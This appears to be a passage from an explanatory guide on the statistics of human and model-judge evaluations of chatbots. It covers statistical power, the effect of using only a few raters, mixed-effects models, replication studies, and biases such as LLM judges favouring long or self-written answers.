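The developer observed a difference of 0.25, just above the threshold. A true difference of 0.25 could easily produce that result, but a much smaller one could also produce it by chance. If most changes to a chatbot bring only small improvements, the second explanation becomes more likely, and the developer should expect a repeat study to show a smaller difference.

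The developer can't settle the matter by putting the observed 0.25 into the power calculation and reporting 58 per cent power. Card and colleagues warn against this because power calculated this way adds no information beyond the p-value. For example, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives a power of about 50 per cent, whatever the true difference is.

If researchers publish mainly significant results, small studies should report larger improvements than big ones. Card and colleagues looked for this pattern in the papers from 2019 and found only a very weak, non-significant correlation. This doesn't rule out exaggeration, because most of the studies were small, which makes a trend with study size hard to see. Also, only 24 per cent of the rating experiments at that conference reported any significance test, so researchers may have selected results that looked good instead, which also favours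 overestimates.

### When a study finds no significant difference

A study with low statistical power will often miss a real improvement, so a non-significant result is poor evidence that two systems are equally good. Suppose the invented study had found a difference of 0.10 instead of 0.25. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from −0.13 to 0.33, so B could be slightly worse than A or a third of a point better.

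A reader could easily mistake a non-significant difference for evidence that two chatbots are equally good. In one of Liu and colleagues' contests, workers who had to choose one reply preferred the first chatbot to the second by 62 to 38 per cent, a significant result. When workers could approve both replies or neither, the first chatbot led by 6 points in each of two versions of the test, and neither lead was significant. Liu and colleagues point out that the chatbots are not necessarily equivalent, and suggest testing again with a smaller minimum difference or higher power.

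*PieArena* (2026), which compares language models with trained students in negotiation exercises, reports a non-significant result more informatively. In one exercise, the difference between people and a model was 0.186 standard deviations. The paper adds that the study had 80 per cent power to detect a difference of 0.465, so it would probably have detected a medium-sized or larger one. But the same figures imply that it would have detected a difference of 0.3 less than half the time.

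They also report a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about three times as likely if people and the model were equally good as if they differed. This is moderate evidence that they were equally good, but the Bayes factor depends on which differences the researchers considered plausible beforehand.

To claim that A and B are practically equal, a developer should first decide which differences are too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that range. If the range is 0.1 points either way, the developer would need about 768 ratings per chatbot even if the observed difference were zero. That is five times as many as the invented study has.

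## What happens when a few people supply all the ratings?

The power formulas assume that ratings are independent, but the invented study's 300 ratings come from only three people. If one of them likes chatty replies and B is the chattier system, that taste raises all 50 of the scores she gives B. Treating those scores as independent means counting her opinion 50 times. Three was also the most common number of raters for a whole experiment in the 2019 papers that Card and colleagues surveyed.

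### What cancels and what doesn't

All three raters scored both systems, so differences in leniency cancel out when the systems are compared, but rater-by-system variation doesn't. Each rater has a personal gap, which is how much higher they would score B than A on average over a very large number of conversations. If the three gaps are 0.60, 0.20 and −0.05, they average 0.25, but a fourth rater could easily have a gap of 0.7 or −0.2.

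The invented study assumes a rater-by-system variance of 0.05 for each system. The gap between one person's long-run average scores for A and B therefore varies across people with a variance of twice that, or 0.10, and a standard deviation of about 0.32. If B is better by 0.25 points on average, about one person in five would still score A higher in the long run. With only three raters, the result depends heavily on how many of them favor A.

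### The calculation, step by step

The variance of the difference between A and B has three parts, and each shrinks with a different sample size:

variance of the difference = 2 × (conversation variance / conversations per system + residual variance / ratings per system) + 2 × rater-by-system variance / raters

For the invented study, this is 2 × (0.20/50 + 0.55/150) + 2 × 0.05/3, or 0.0487. The table compares this value with the one we get by treating all ratings as independent and dividing every source of variation by 150.

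| Source of variation | Ratings treated as independent | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 0.0027 | 0.0080 |
| Leniency | 0.0027 | 0 |
| Rater-by-system | 0.0007 | 0.0333 |
| Residual | 0.0073 | 0.0073 |
| Total (before rounding the parts) | 0.0133 | 0.0487 |
| Standard error | 0.115 | 0.22 |

The developer's test divides the difference of 0.25 by 0.115, which gives z = 2.17 and a p-value of 0.03. With the correct standard error, z is 1.13 and the p-value is about 0.26. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.68, so the data are compatible with A being slightly better or B being much better. The 150 ratings per system provide about as much information as 41 independent ones.

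If A and B were equally good, the developer's test would also give a false positive about 30 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. If B is 0.25 points better, a correct test has only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting the difference, compared with the 58 per cent that the simple formula gives.

All these figures depend on the assumed variances. The rater-by-system part matters most:

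| Rater-by-system variance | Standard error | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 2.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 (assumed) | 0.22 | 1.13 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.38 |

So the developer's result is significant only if the three raters' tastes are almost perfectly representative of everyone's. For their simulations, Card and colleagues estimated how much raters' personal gaps vary. Converted to a 1-to-5 scale, the standard deviation was about 0.16 in their low-variance setting and 0.44 in their high-variance setting, which they considered typical of most of their data. These correspond to rater-by-system variances of about 0.01 and 0.10, so the assumed 0.05 is plausible but may be too low.

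### More conversations or more raters?

A developer who gets a disappointing p-value will probably want to collect more conversations, which is often easier than finding more people. This hardly helps if the same three people rate them:

| Design | Raters | Conversations per system | Total ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented study | 3 | 50 | 300 | 0.22 |
| Twice as many conversations | 3 | 100 | 600 | 0.20 |
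| Unlimited conversations | 3 | – | – | 0.18 |
| Same ratings, more raters | 30 | 50 | 300 | 0.137 |
| Redesigned study | 72 | 120 | 720 | 0.088 |

Doubling the number of conversations raises the incorrect test's false positive rate from 30 to 43 per cent, because its estimated standard error falls much faster than the true one.

Spreading the original 300 ratings over 30 people, who each score five conversations per system, reduces the standard error to 0.137, but an observed difference of 0.25 still has a p-value of about 0.07. To detect a true difference of that size with 80 per cent power, the developer needs about 72 raters, each scoring five conversations per system, with three ratings for each of the 240 conversations. This estimate changes fairly little with the assumed rater-by-system variation. With the same workload per rater, the study needs about 60 raters if that variation is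 zero and about 84 if it is twice the assumed value.

Every rater needs to score both systems. If 15 of the 30 people scored only A and the other 15 scored only B, differences in leniency would no longer cancel out. The standard error would go back up to 0.22, so recruiting the 27 extra people would not have made the comparison more precise.

When conversations are easy to collect, rating each one only once is also more efficient. If thirty people each scored five different conversations per system, the standard error would fall to 0.115. But nobody could then check how well raters agree about the same conversation.

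Head-to-head choices have the same problem. Detecting a true win rate of 60 per cent with 90 per cent power takes 263 independent judgements. If three people supply all 263, and win rates vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error roughly doubles, from 3.1 to 6.5 percentage points, and power falls to about a third.

### A real study with three raters

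Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found this problem in their own work. They had asked eight language models to use emojis to summarise the emotion of sentences. Three fluent Bangla speakers then scored each model's summaries of 290 sentences on a scale of 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings.

The original analysis found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of systems. A test that treats the raters as a sample from a larger population found none. The F ratio for the overall comparison also fell. This ratio compares the variation between systems with the variation expected from noise, and is about 1 if the systems are equally good. It was 18.62 when the noise included only the residual, and 0.59 when it included rater-by-system variation.

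The ranking also depended on who was on the panel. Claude 3 Haiku ranked third with all three raters, first when one of them was left out, and last when a different one was left out. All three raters agreed on which model was better in only five of the 28 pairs.

Sadab and Sakhawat found a likely reason for the disagreement. Some models used nearly five emojis per sentence and others fewer than three. One rater's score rose by 0.33 points for every extra emoji, another's by 0.09, and the third's hardly changed. A preference for longer output, which varied from person to person, therefore made some models appear better than others.

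Emoji summaries are very different from conversations, and the raters had similar ages and educations. Still, the published figures imply a rater-by-system variance of about 0.07, close to the 0.05 in the invented study.

Evidence from larger groups of raters supports this. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used 350 conversations that the same 123 people had rated for safety. They repeatedly drew random samples of these ratings and used them to compare two simulated models, one of which they had made slightly worse. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.045 when they kept track of each rater across conversations, but 0.019 when they didn't. In another data set, each group of people had rated a batch of 20 social media comments. Keeping the batches together raised the number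 of ratings needed for significance from 500 to 2,500. The researchers tried only a few sample sizes, so this increase is approximate.

### Mixed-effects models

The calculation for the invented study starts from known variances. In practice, a developer has to estimate them from the ratings, usually with a *mixed-effects model*. For the invented study, the model would be:

score = overall average + system + conversation + leniency + rater's response to the system + residual

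The system term is a *fixed effect* because A and B are the only systems the developer wants to compare. The terms for conversations, leniency and raters' responses to the systems are *random effects*. The model treats these conversations and raters as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. Statisticians call the leniency term a random intercept and the response term a random slope.

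To fit the model, the developer needs to know who gave each rating and to which conversation. Each rater has to score several conversations with both systems, and some conversations need more than one rater so that the developer can separate real differences between conversations from the residual. Pandita and colleagues note that public data sets often leave out the rater identifiers, so nobody else can do this analysis.

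Some studies use a mixed-effects model but omit the random slope. Lu and colleagues included an intercept for each of their 38 participants to account for leniency, but no term for participants who especially liked or disliked the language model's replies. This matters much less with 38 people than with three, but it may have made their results look more certain than they were. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, tested this kind of omission on simulated data about plants on two to eight mountains. When the effect of temperature differed between mountains, omitting the random slope led to overconfident results.

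An intercept can be misleading by itself. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), three raters scored computer code from several models. The estimated variance in their leniency was 0.0014, compared with 2.8027 for everything else, and the paper concludes that the raters were highly consistent. But the small variance shows only that their average scores were similar, and even raters with identical averages can rank the code very differently.

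### Generalizability theory

Educational testing has its own version of this approach, *generalizability theory*, which researchers use to plan and analyse studies. In a generalizability study, or G-study, they estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. They then use those estimates in a decision study, or D-study, to predict how reliable other designs would be, as in the table of designs for the invented study.

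In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) explains the method with simulated data in which three language models rate 120 short texts. Each model rates every text five times with each of four versions of the instructions. Repeated ratings by the same model with the same instructions agree closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94. But the reliability of a single rating is only 0.74 once differences between models and instructions count as error. Averaging five ratings from the same model and instructions raises it to 0.78, while averaging four ratings from two models, each using two versions of the instructions, raises it to 0.88. As in the invented study, adding new sources of judgement is better than collecting more ratings from the same source.

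Sadab and Sakhawat estimated in a D-study that they would need 27 raters to rank the eight models with a reliability of 0.8. With three raters, no number of sentences would be enough. The figure of 27 is probably too low, because it appears to treat all the spread between the models' average scores as real, although some of it comes from the three raters' tastes. The usual estimate subtracts that part, which would leave nothing here because the F ratio was below 1. The data therefore can't show how many raters would be enough.

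### Why three raters can't reveal how much raters differ

A better statistical model can't make up for having only three raters. If their personal gaps have a variance of 0.10, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the variance among all raters runs from about 0.03 to 4. With 20 raters, it would run from about 0.06 to 0.21. Kishore's example has the same problem, with an estimated variance in strictness between the three language models of 0.077 and an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

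The estimate can also be zero by chance. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* warns that this may happen with fewer than five groups, and that the model then behaves as if the groups did not differ. This would happen about one time in six in the invented study, even though the true rater-by-system variance is 0.05. The developer would then get a standard error of about 0.12 and might report a significant improvement.

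A correct test must allow for this uncertainty. With three raters, the threshold for significance rises from about two standard errors to more than three, so B would have to lead by roughly 0.7 points. The p-value for the actual difference rises from 0.26 to about 0.35.

Oberpriller and colleagues cite rules of thumb for how many groups (here, raters) are needed to estimate the variance between them: five to eight in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology. They point out that these thresholds seem arbitrary. In *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, Gomes (2022) found in simulations that having fewer than five groups did not bias the estimates of the effects researchers usually care about. But his groups differed only in their average level, like raters who differ only in leniency. He didn't test the main problem in a small rating study, which is that raters can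 respond differently to the systems they rate.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot to find out where the variation comes from. A pilot would help rating studies too, as long as it has many raters. Twenty people who each score a few conversations would reveal more about rater-by-system variation than three people who score hundreds.

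### Doesn't Arena data show that this is negligible?

Lee seems to provide evidence against this. He compared ordinary standard errors for Chatbot Arena votes with standard errors that allow for related judgements, and found practically no difference (the median ratio was 1.000). He concluded that some comparisons are hard to settle because the differences between models are small, rather than because the votes lack independence.

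However, Lee's check concerned repeated prompts, not repeated raters. It allowed votes on the same prompt to be related, but more than 99.9 per cent of the prompts for a given pair of models appeared only once, so the check had almost nothing to detect. Because it didn't account for who cast each vote, it would have given the same answer if one person had cast them all.

Lee's calculations show that even a tiny correlation between judgements can matter. Detecting a win rate of 55 per cent takes 1,051 independent judgements. If every pair of judgements has a correlation of 0.0001, it takes 1,174, and at 0.001 no number is enough. The calculations with correlation are a worst case, because they treat all the judgements as one related group.

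Repeated voting may well be a minor problem in the Arena, where no small panel supplies all the votes. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) describes a release of about 1.8 million votes with a scrambled identifier for each voter, so researchers could check this. Differences in taste may still affect the results. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that the Arena's scoring rule is inaccurate for contests between closely related models, and could not rule out differences between voters as a cause. Results from a large crowd of voters can't show that three raters are enough.

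### When a fixed panel is legitimate

Sometimes the raters are the only people whose judgement matters. A hospital might have three pharmacists who must approve every answer a chatbot gives about medicines. If all three rate the chatbots being compared, the hospital doesn't need to know what other pharmacists would think, so it can treat the raters as fixed and leave rater-by-system variation out of the standard error.

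For the invented study, this gives a standard error of 0.12 and a p-value of 0.04, so the result is significant again. But the claim is now much narrower: these three people, on average, would give B higher scores than A in other conversations of the same kind. Kishore makes the same point about language models as raters. Treating the three models as fixed raises reliability from 0.93 to 0.98, but the scores then describe only those three models' judgments.

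Whether to treat something as fixed or random depends on the intended claim, and one study can do both. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) treated the two types of writing task in a Chinese exam as fixed, because every version of the exam has both. It treated the raters as random, because other people would mark other versions.

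Expertise alone doesn't justify a fixed panel. If a developer wants to claim that doctors in general prefer B, three doctors who prefer it are still a sample of three. A claim about doctors also may not apply to patients. Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, had four groups of people evaluate the same four chatbots. Scores on a rating scale were mostly similar across groups, though people with different levels of chatbot expertise disagreed on some points. The results of side-by-side comparisons varied more between groups.

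## Would a second study give the same answer?

The standard error of 0.22 for chatbots A and B predicts how much the result would vary if somebody ran the study again with three new raters and 100 new conversations. The direct way to check this prediction is to run a second study, though what that study can show depends on which parts of the first it changes.

### Three kinds of repeat

Repeating a study with the same raters tests whether each rater is consistent. If one scored carelessly the first time, the second set of scores will differ. But if all three like chatty replies, B will win again for the same reason, so a matching result is no evidence of what other people prefer.

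Recruiting new raters from the same pool, such as the same crowdsourcing site, tests whether the result depended on the original raters. The instructions, software and analysis stay the same, and so does any bias they contain. The pool itself changes a little, since Smith and colleagues found that scores varied with the day they were collected.

A repeat by a new team is the hardest test to pass, because the new team works without the first team's unwritten habits and may recruit raters from a different population. It is also the hardest to interpret, since a different answer could come from the raters, the instructions or something nobody wrote down.

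The variances in the invented study imply how much B's lead would typically change between two studies:

| What the second study uses | Standard deviation of the change in B's lead |
|---|---|
| Same raters, same conversations | at most 0.12 |
| Same raters, new conversations | 0.18 |
| New raters, same conversations | 0.29 |
| New raters, new conversations | 0.31 |

The table has no row for a new team or population because the first study does not measure how much teams or populations differ. If B's true advantage is 0.25, B would lead in about 87 per cent of repeats with new raters and new conversations. If the original three raters favour B by 0.25 in the long run, B would lead in about 98 per cent of repeats with those three.

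### A live evaluation that ran twice

The best direct evidence on dialogue systems comes from *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022). They tested five models, each with and without a persona (a short description of a made-up personality), for a total of ten chatbots. Crowdworkers chose a topic, chatted with a system and then rated the conversation from 0 to 100 on seven statements, such as that it had been fun.

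Each worker talked to five of the chatbots and, without knowing it, to a sixth that was deliberately bad. The bad chatbot picked replies at random from other dialogues and garbled some of the words. Ji and colleagues kept a worker's ratings only if the worker scored it significantly lower than the others. This check excludes workers who give everything a high score, but it doesn't require workers to agree with each other. The researchers also adjusted the scores for each worker's leniency, then ran the whole evaluation a second time.

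| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 249 | 248 |
| Workers who passed the check | 173 | 139 |
| Conversations | 1,525 | 1,480 |
| Conversations kept | 1,075 | 838 |

The chatbots' overall scores in the two runs correlated at 0.969. For individual qualities, the correlation ranged from 0.65 for how robotic the chatbot seemed to 0.96 for fluency. Significance tests at the 0.05 level gave the same result in both runs for 82 per cent of pairs of chatbots, or about 37 of the 45.

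This is strong evidence that a large evaluation can be repeatable, even though the share of workers who passed the check fell from 70 to 56 per cent. But the correlation is high partly because some of the chatbots were much better than others. The ten chatbots' overall scores had a standard deviation of about 0.28. With a correlation of 0.969, each score contains noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the gap between two chatbots could easily change by 0.10 from one run to the next. Six of the nine gaps between chatbots next to each other in the ranking were about that size or smaller.

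Scores from a third run, in which the researchers set the topics, correlated with the first run's at 0.984, but the chatbots in second and third place swapped. Each run had well over 100 raters left after the check, so the study is poor evidence that a panel of three would give equally repeatable results.

### When each team writes its own rules

Ji and colleagues used the same instructions in both runs they compared. In *Common Law Annotations* (2023), Lee, DeLucia and colleagues tested what happens when separate teams develop their own. Twelve researchers worked in pairs, each pair standing in for a research group. They scored chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness, starting from the same one-sentence definitions. Between rounds, each pair discussed its disagreements and made rules for difficult cases. The title compares these rules to common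 law, in which courts in different countries build up different precedents.

Two of the pairs kept rating the same 50 replies until their average kappa reached 0.7, then did the same with a new set. Even so, partners agreed more with each other than with the other pair. One pair judged information content by how specific a reply was, while the other looked at how many sentences it had and whether its facts were correct. The remaining four pairs, who moved on to new replies after every discussion, never reached 0.7. They disagreed about whether a reply that merely repeated the other speaker's words could count as humanlike.

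Lee and colleagues then gave each pair's guidelines to crowdworkers. The table shows the average kappa for the workers who used the last four sets of guidelines:

| | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with the same guidelines | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Workers with different guidelines | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Sharing guidelines seems to have helped, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. For information content, the advantage comes entirely from one pair's guidelines. Without them, the figures are 0.23 for workers with the same guidelines and 0.26 for workers with different ones. All the averages are also low, even though every worker had agreed with the researchers at above 0.7 in a pilot, so passing a short qualifying test doesn't guarantee later agreement.

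Lee and colleagues warn against treating reliability as proof that a result is reproducible or valid. High agreement may only mean that the raters share rules their team invented. Suppose chatbot B writes longer but vaguer replies than chatbot A. A team that counts sentences would score B higher for information content, while a team that looks for specific detail would score A higher. Both teams could report a kappa of 0.7. But the experiment didn't compare how the pairs ranked the chatbots, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

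### Repeating published studies

ReproHum, a project with partners at more than 20 institutions, set out to repeat published rating studies in language processing. The first obstacle was finding studies that anyone could repeat. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, searched a leading conference and journal for papers from 2018 to 2022:

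| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 177 |
| Suitable and affordable to repeat | 116 |
| Authors replied | 45 |
| Authors supplied enough material to continue | 20 |
| Researchers obtained all the details they needed | 15 |

The first cut removed papers without a rating study of their own, along with studies that needed specialists such as doctors or more than $2,000 in payments to raters. Fewer than 5 per cent of the remaining 116 could be repeated from published information alone. Even the number of raters was unclear in 59 of the 116. When authors replied but couldn't help, the most common reason was that they had changed jobs and nobody had kept the files. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examines how well more recent papers report such details.

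The 15 remaining papers, 13 per cent of the 116, are the ones whose studies an outsider could repeat. The results of the other studies may still be sound. But when the project looked closely at six experiments, it found flaws or errors in five. The researchers gave up on exact copies and decided to correct and standardise the experiments before having two laboratories repeat each one.

Whether a repeat succeeds depends partly on how one compares the results. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, separates several measures, including how far the scores move and how many pairs of systems keep their order. The second matters more to a claim of improvement. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report eight new repeats of six experiments, none of them about chatbots:

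| What raters judged | Raters (original; repeats) | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions and answers | 5; 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Factual truth of definitions | 2; 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Informativeness of summaries | 7; 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning kept in restyled sentences | 6; 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4; 4 and 4 | 1 of 1 and 0 of 1 |
| Meaning kept in paraphrases | unknown; 120 and 120 | 6 of 6 and 6 of 6 |

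Five of the eight repeats put every pair in the original order. The readability study is one of them, although its new raters were stricter and all the scores fell by 0.6 to 0.9 points. The best system scored 4.71 in the original study, while questions and answers written by people scored 4.38 in the repeat. Anyone who compared those two scores would wrongly conclude that the system wrote better than people.

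The three failures differ in seriousness. In the second repeat on overall quality, the two systems were practically tied, so their change of order is hardly surprising. The study of factual truth is more worrying. Its two original raters agreed that 16, 33 and 67 per cent of the three systems' definitions contained errors. The two new raters agreed on 57, 51 and 54 per cent. In the study of restyled sentences, the system that originally scored highest scored lowest in the repeat.

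Across 26 sets of evaluations from 2023 to 2025, Belz and colleagues found that scores tended to change less between repeats in studies with more raters. Scores also changed less when raters compared systems than when they scored each one separately. The second pattern is partly automatic, because a strict rater can't lower the scores of every system in a comparison. The first pattern has exceptions, such as a study with three raters that was among the most repeatable on all three qualities that laboratories tested. The studies also differed in their tasks and questions, so the first pattern doesn't prove that having more raters made scores more repeatable.

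### A successful repeat with three raters

Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated a study of explanations for fact-checking verdicts. Three doctoral students ranked three explanations of each of 40 verdicts by how well they covered the important points. One explanation came from human fact-checkers and the other two from different versions of a computer model. The table gives the average ranks in both studies for the same 40 items, where 1 is best:

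| Explanation | Original raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.47 | 1.58 |
| Model trained to explain and judge claims together | 1.69 | 1.83 |
| Model trained to explain only | 1.88 | 2.03 |

Both studies produced the same order, although agreement between raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.27 in the first and 0.35 in the second. One new rater preferred the first model to the human explanations, but all six raters across the two studies ranked the first model above the second. If people had no general preference between the models, six raters would all lean the same way only about 3 per cent of the time, so the six together are better evidence than either panel alone.

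Both panels read the same texts, as was usual in the ReproHum repeats. A successful repeat of this kind shows that the result holds with different raters and a different team, but not that the model would win on new texts. This limit matters for chatbots because every new user creates a new conversation.

### Would a much larger study settle it?

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, tested whether having far more votes than a small panel can provide makes a ranking stable. They used 57,477 votes from the website Chatbot Arena. Its ranking gives each model a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. The researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking.

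Removing two votes, or 0.00348 per cent of the total, was enough to change the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version originally in second place had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th.

This is a worst-case test. The researchers looked for a pair of votes whose removal would change the result most, out of about 1.65 billion possible pairs among 57,477 votes. A second study would collect new votes, with unexpected losses for both models, rather than select votes for their effect on the result. When Huang and colleagues instead removed 1 per cent of the votes at random, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials.

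The 77 per cent doesn't predict how often a new study would agree either, because every trial kept 99 per cent of the original votes. A rough calculation gives a better estimate. Removing a random 1 per cent of votes typically changes the gap between two models by about a tenth of the gap's standard error. To stay ahead in 77 per cent of trials, the leader must have had a lead of only about 0.07 standard errors. Even if that were the true lead, the same model would beat its rival in only about 53 per cent of studies with 57,477 new votes. The two models were practically tied, which is why two votes could change their order.

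Collecting many votes makes clear differences very certain and small ones easier to detect. It can't produce a winner when people like two models equally, and it doesn't remove a bias that many voters share. MT-Bench had only 3,355 human votes, but its top ranking was much harder to change, since 92 votes had to be removed before a different model came first. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert raters and carefully written questions may explain this. A larger gap between its top two models would also make the ranking harder to change, and this comparison can't separate the explanations.

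The same kind of check works for small studies. In the invented study, suppose two of the ratings of A were 1s. Leaving them out would raise A's average from 3.75 to about 3.79 and the developer's p-value from 0.03 to about 0.06. The claim of a significant improvement would therefore depend on two of the 300 ratings, even before accounting for there being only three raters.

### Do different groups prefer the same systems?

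In Amazon's first Alexa contest for conversational systems, ordinary Alexa users and volunteers among Amazon's employees, whom the company treated as experts, scored conversations from 1 to 5. According to Ji and colleagues, the two groups' overall scores had a correlation of 0.93, but the employees' average was 20 per cent lower.

The correlation suggests that the two groups mostly ranked the chatbots alike. But Amazon didn't publish the number of judgements behind it, so it's hard to know how much weight to give it. Amazon also combined six narrower measures, such as coherence and the range of topics, into another score. That score's correlation with users' ratings was only 0.66, so what was measured may have mattered more than who did the rating.

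Experts and crowdworkers don't always agree this well. Lee and colleagues cite an evaluation of computer-written summaries in which experts and crowdworkers each agreed reasonably well among themselves, but the two groups' ratings were uncorrelated. A study using either group alone could have reported good reliability. Finch, Finch and Choi found that groups of raters can differ over chatbots too.

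Smith and colleagues' contests are the most useful evidence on whether people who chat with a system agree with people who only read transcripts. The two groups preferred the same chatbot whenever there was a clear winner, though the margin could differ. Both groups were paid workers, so the contests don't show what real users would prefer.

If a later study with real users contradicts an earlier one with paid workers, the earlier study may still have measured its own raters' preferences correctly. For example, doctors might consistently prefer chatbot A for its precision, while patients prefer chatbot B because they can understand it. The developer would then have to offer each group a different chatbot or decide which group's preference matters more.

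## Can model judges make up for having few raters?

A model judge can score thousands of conversations quickly and cheaply, which appeals to a developer who has only three raters. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed model judges because human preferences are expensive and laborious to collect. The developer can replace the raters with the judge, or keep a small sample of human ratings and use the judge to extend it.

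Developers who replace raters with a model judge still need a human study, because the usual reason to trust a judge is that its scores correlate with people's. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies that compared judges with human experts this way and reports correlations from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Any weakness in the human ratings makes such a comparison weaker evidence about the judge.

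### How high can the correlation go?

Because of attenuation, even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about 0.45 with single ratings in the invented study, and about 0.65 with averages of three ratings. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) shows how to estimate this ceiling for a real data set. The square of the ceiling is roughly the correlation between two independent rounds of human ratings of the same items.

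A judge can agree with raters more than they agree with each other. In the invented study, two randomly chosen people's ratings would correlate at only about 0.20, but a perfect judge's ratings would correlate at 0.45 with either person's. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) sets a lower bar by treating agreement between people as the practical ceiling, on the grounds that nobody can expect a judge to exceed it.

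The usual comparison can also make a model judge look better than it is. *Rating the Pitch* compares the average correlation between pairs of raters with the judge's correlation with the consensus of all three raters, which is less noisy than any one person's scores. In the invented study, a judge exactly as noisy as one rater would have a correlation of 0.29 with the average of three others, compared with 0.20 between two raters.

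*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) avoids this confusion by reporting two benchmarks for software that scores language learners' speech. A single rater correlated at 0.62 with the consensus, but the consensus was so reliable that a perfect scorer could have reached 0.99. Software that exceeds 0.62 is better than one rater but may still be far from perfect.

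### Biases that judges and raters share

A high correlation can be misleading too. Suppose the three raters in the invented study reward long replies, length is unrelated to quality, and it adds 0.20 to the variance between conversations, as much as quality does. The table compares three imaginary judges:

| What the judge scores | Correlation with the raters' average | Correlation with true quality |
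|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Length only | 0.55 | 0 |
| Quality and length equally | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Validating a model judge against these raters can't distinguish a perfect judge from one that only measures length. A developer who chose the judge with the highest correlation with the raters' scores would pick the one that shares their bias.

Real model judges do tend to favour longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers to each one. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. The models also ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. In simulated consultations between doctors and patients, this self-preference was 0.53 to 0.62 places. The judges weren't told which model wrote each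 answer, and telling them slightly reduced the self-preference, so hiding names doesn't fix it. Doctors had not finished their own ratings, so it isn't known whether the longer answers were better.

If chatbot B runs on the same model as the judge and chatbot A doesn't, B could gain an advantage that adding more conversations wouldn't remove.

How well a model judge appears to perform can also depend on who the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two panels that had scored the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. Across four qualities, the judge's correlations with the three experts ranged from 0.43 to 0.61, but its correlations with the five crowdworkers were only 0.03 to 0.07. Noise can't explain the difference, because the crowdworkers' average scores had a reliability of about 0.83. The crowdworkers were consistently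 measuring something different from the experts. Their scores varied with the article but hardly at all with the system that had summarised it, so they are a poor basis for comparing systems.

The panels also followed different procedures. The experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores before the second, so Narayanan can't say why the panels diverged. But the same model judge could look well validated or useless depending on which panel a developer recruited.

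### Where judges match people and where they don't

Judges do better on items that people agree about. In the UPHELD data, Subasic and colleagues compared the judge's answer with the most common answer among five raters:

| Agreement among the five raters | Judge using a 1-to-5 scale | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two gave the same answer | 34% | 75.5% |
| Three or four did | 38% | 80% |
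| All five did | 63% | 93% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because a random guess is right more often with two options than with five. The figures probably rise within each column because items that divide people are harder to judge, and because the most common answer among divided raters is a less trustworthy standard. A developer who tested a judge only on unanimous items would get a misleadingly high figure that applied to about a quarter of the data.

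The model judges' scores for content correlated with people's at only 0.23 to 0.40, while a simple measure of similarity in meaning reached 0.58. This comparison may be unfair. People rated how closely a reply matched a scriptwriter's version, but Subasic and colleagues describe the judges as working without that version, so the judges may not have been rating the same thing.

The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict the human scores from 12 automatic measures, including judge scores. For content, its predictions correlated with the human scores at 0.63 on UPHELD but at only 0.23 and 0.32 on two other collections of dialogues. Good validation results on one kind of conversation are therefore weak evidence that a model will predict human scores well on another.

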